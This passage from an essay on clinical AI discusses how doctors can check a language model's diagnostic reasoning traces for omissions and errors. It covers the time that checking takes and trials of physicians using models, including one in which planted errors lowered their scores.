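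To catch omissions, the doctor has to start from the record instead of the trace. She could list the important findings and then check whether the trace accounts for each one. That would reveal the blocked vein, but she would have done much of the diagnostic work herself. It also wouldn't catch every error. When R1 chose surgery over heparin for the blocked artery, the trace included all the findings, but R1 chose the wrong treatment to do first.

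Checking a trace also takes time. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether access to a language model improved physicians' diagnostic reasoning. Physicians with access spent an average of 519 seconds, or just under nine minutes, on each case, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. A typical trace in Young's data would take about 13 minutes to read. If it made 30 claims and each took half a minute to look up, checking them would take another 15 minutes. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify, so they may check the longest traces least.

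A doctor can save time by checking only the claims that would change the answer if they were false. In the red-eye trace, the doctor would look at the pupil again and consider whether anything else could have widened it. But choosing those claims takes expertise, and a specialist who can do it quickly may need the trace least.

Few trials indicate how well doctors would do this. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed the same 40 cases first without and then with a model's help, but they were not allowed to consult textbooks, guidelines or online resources between the two rounds. The physicians in the Pakistani trial could use conventional references throughout, but the planted errors still lowered their scores.
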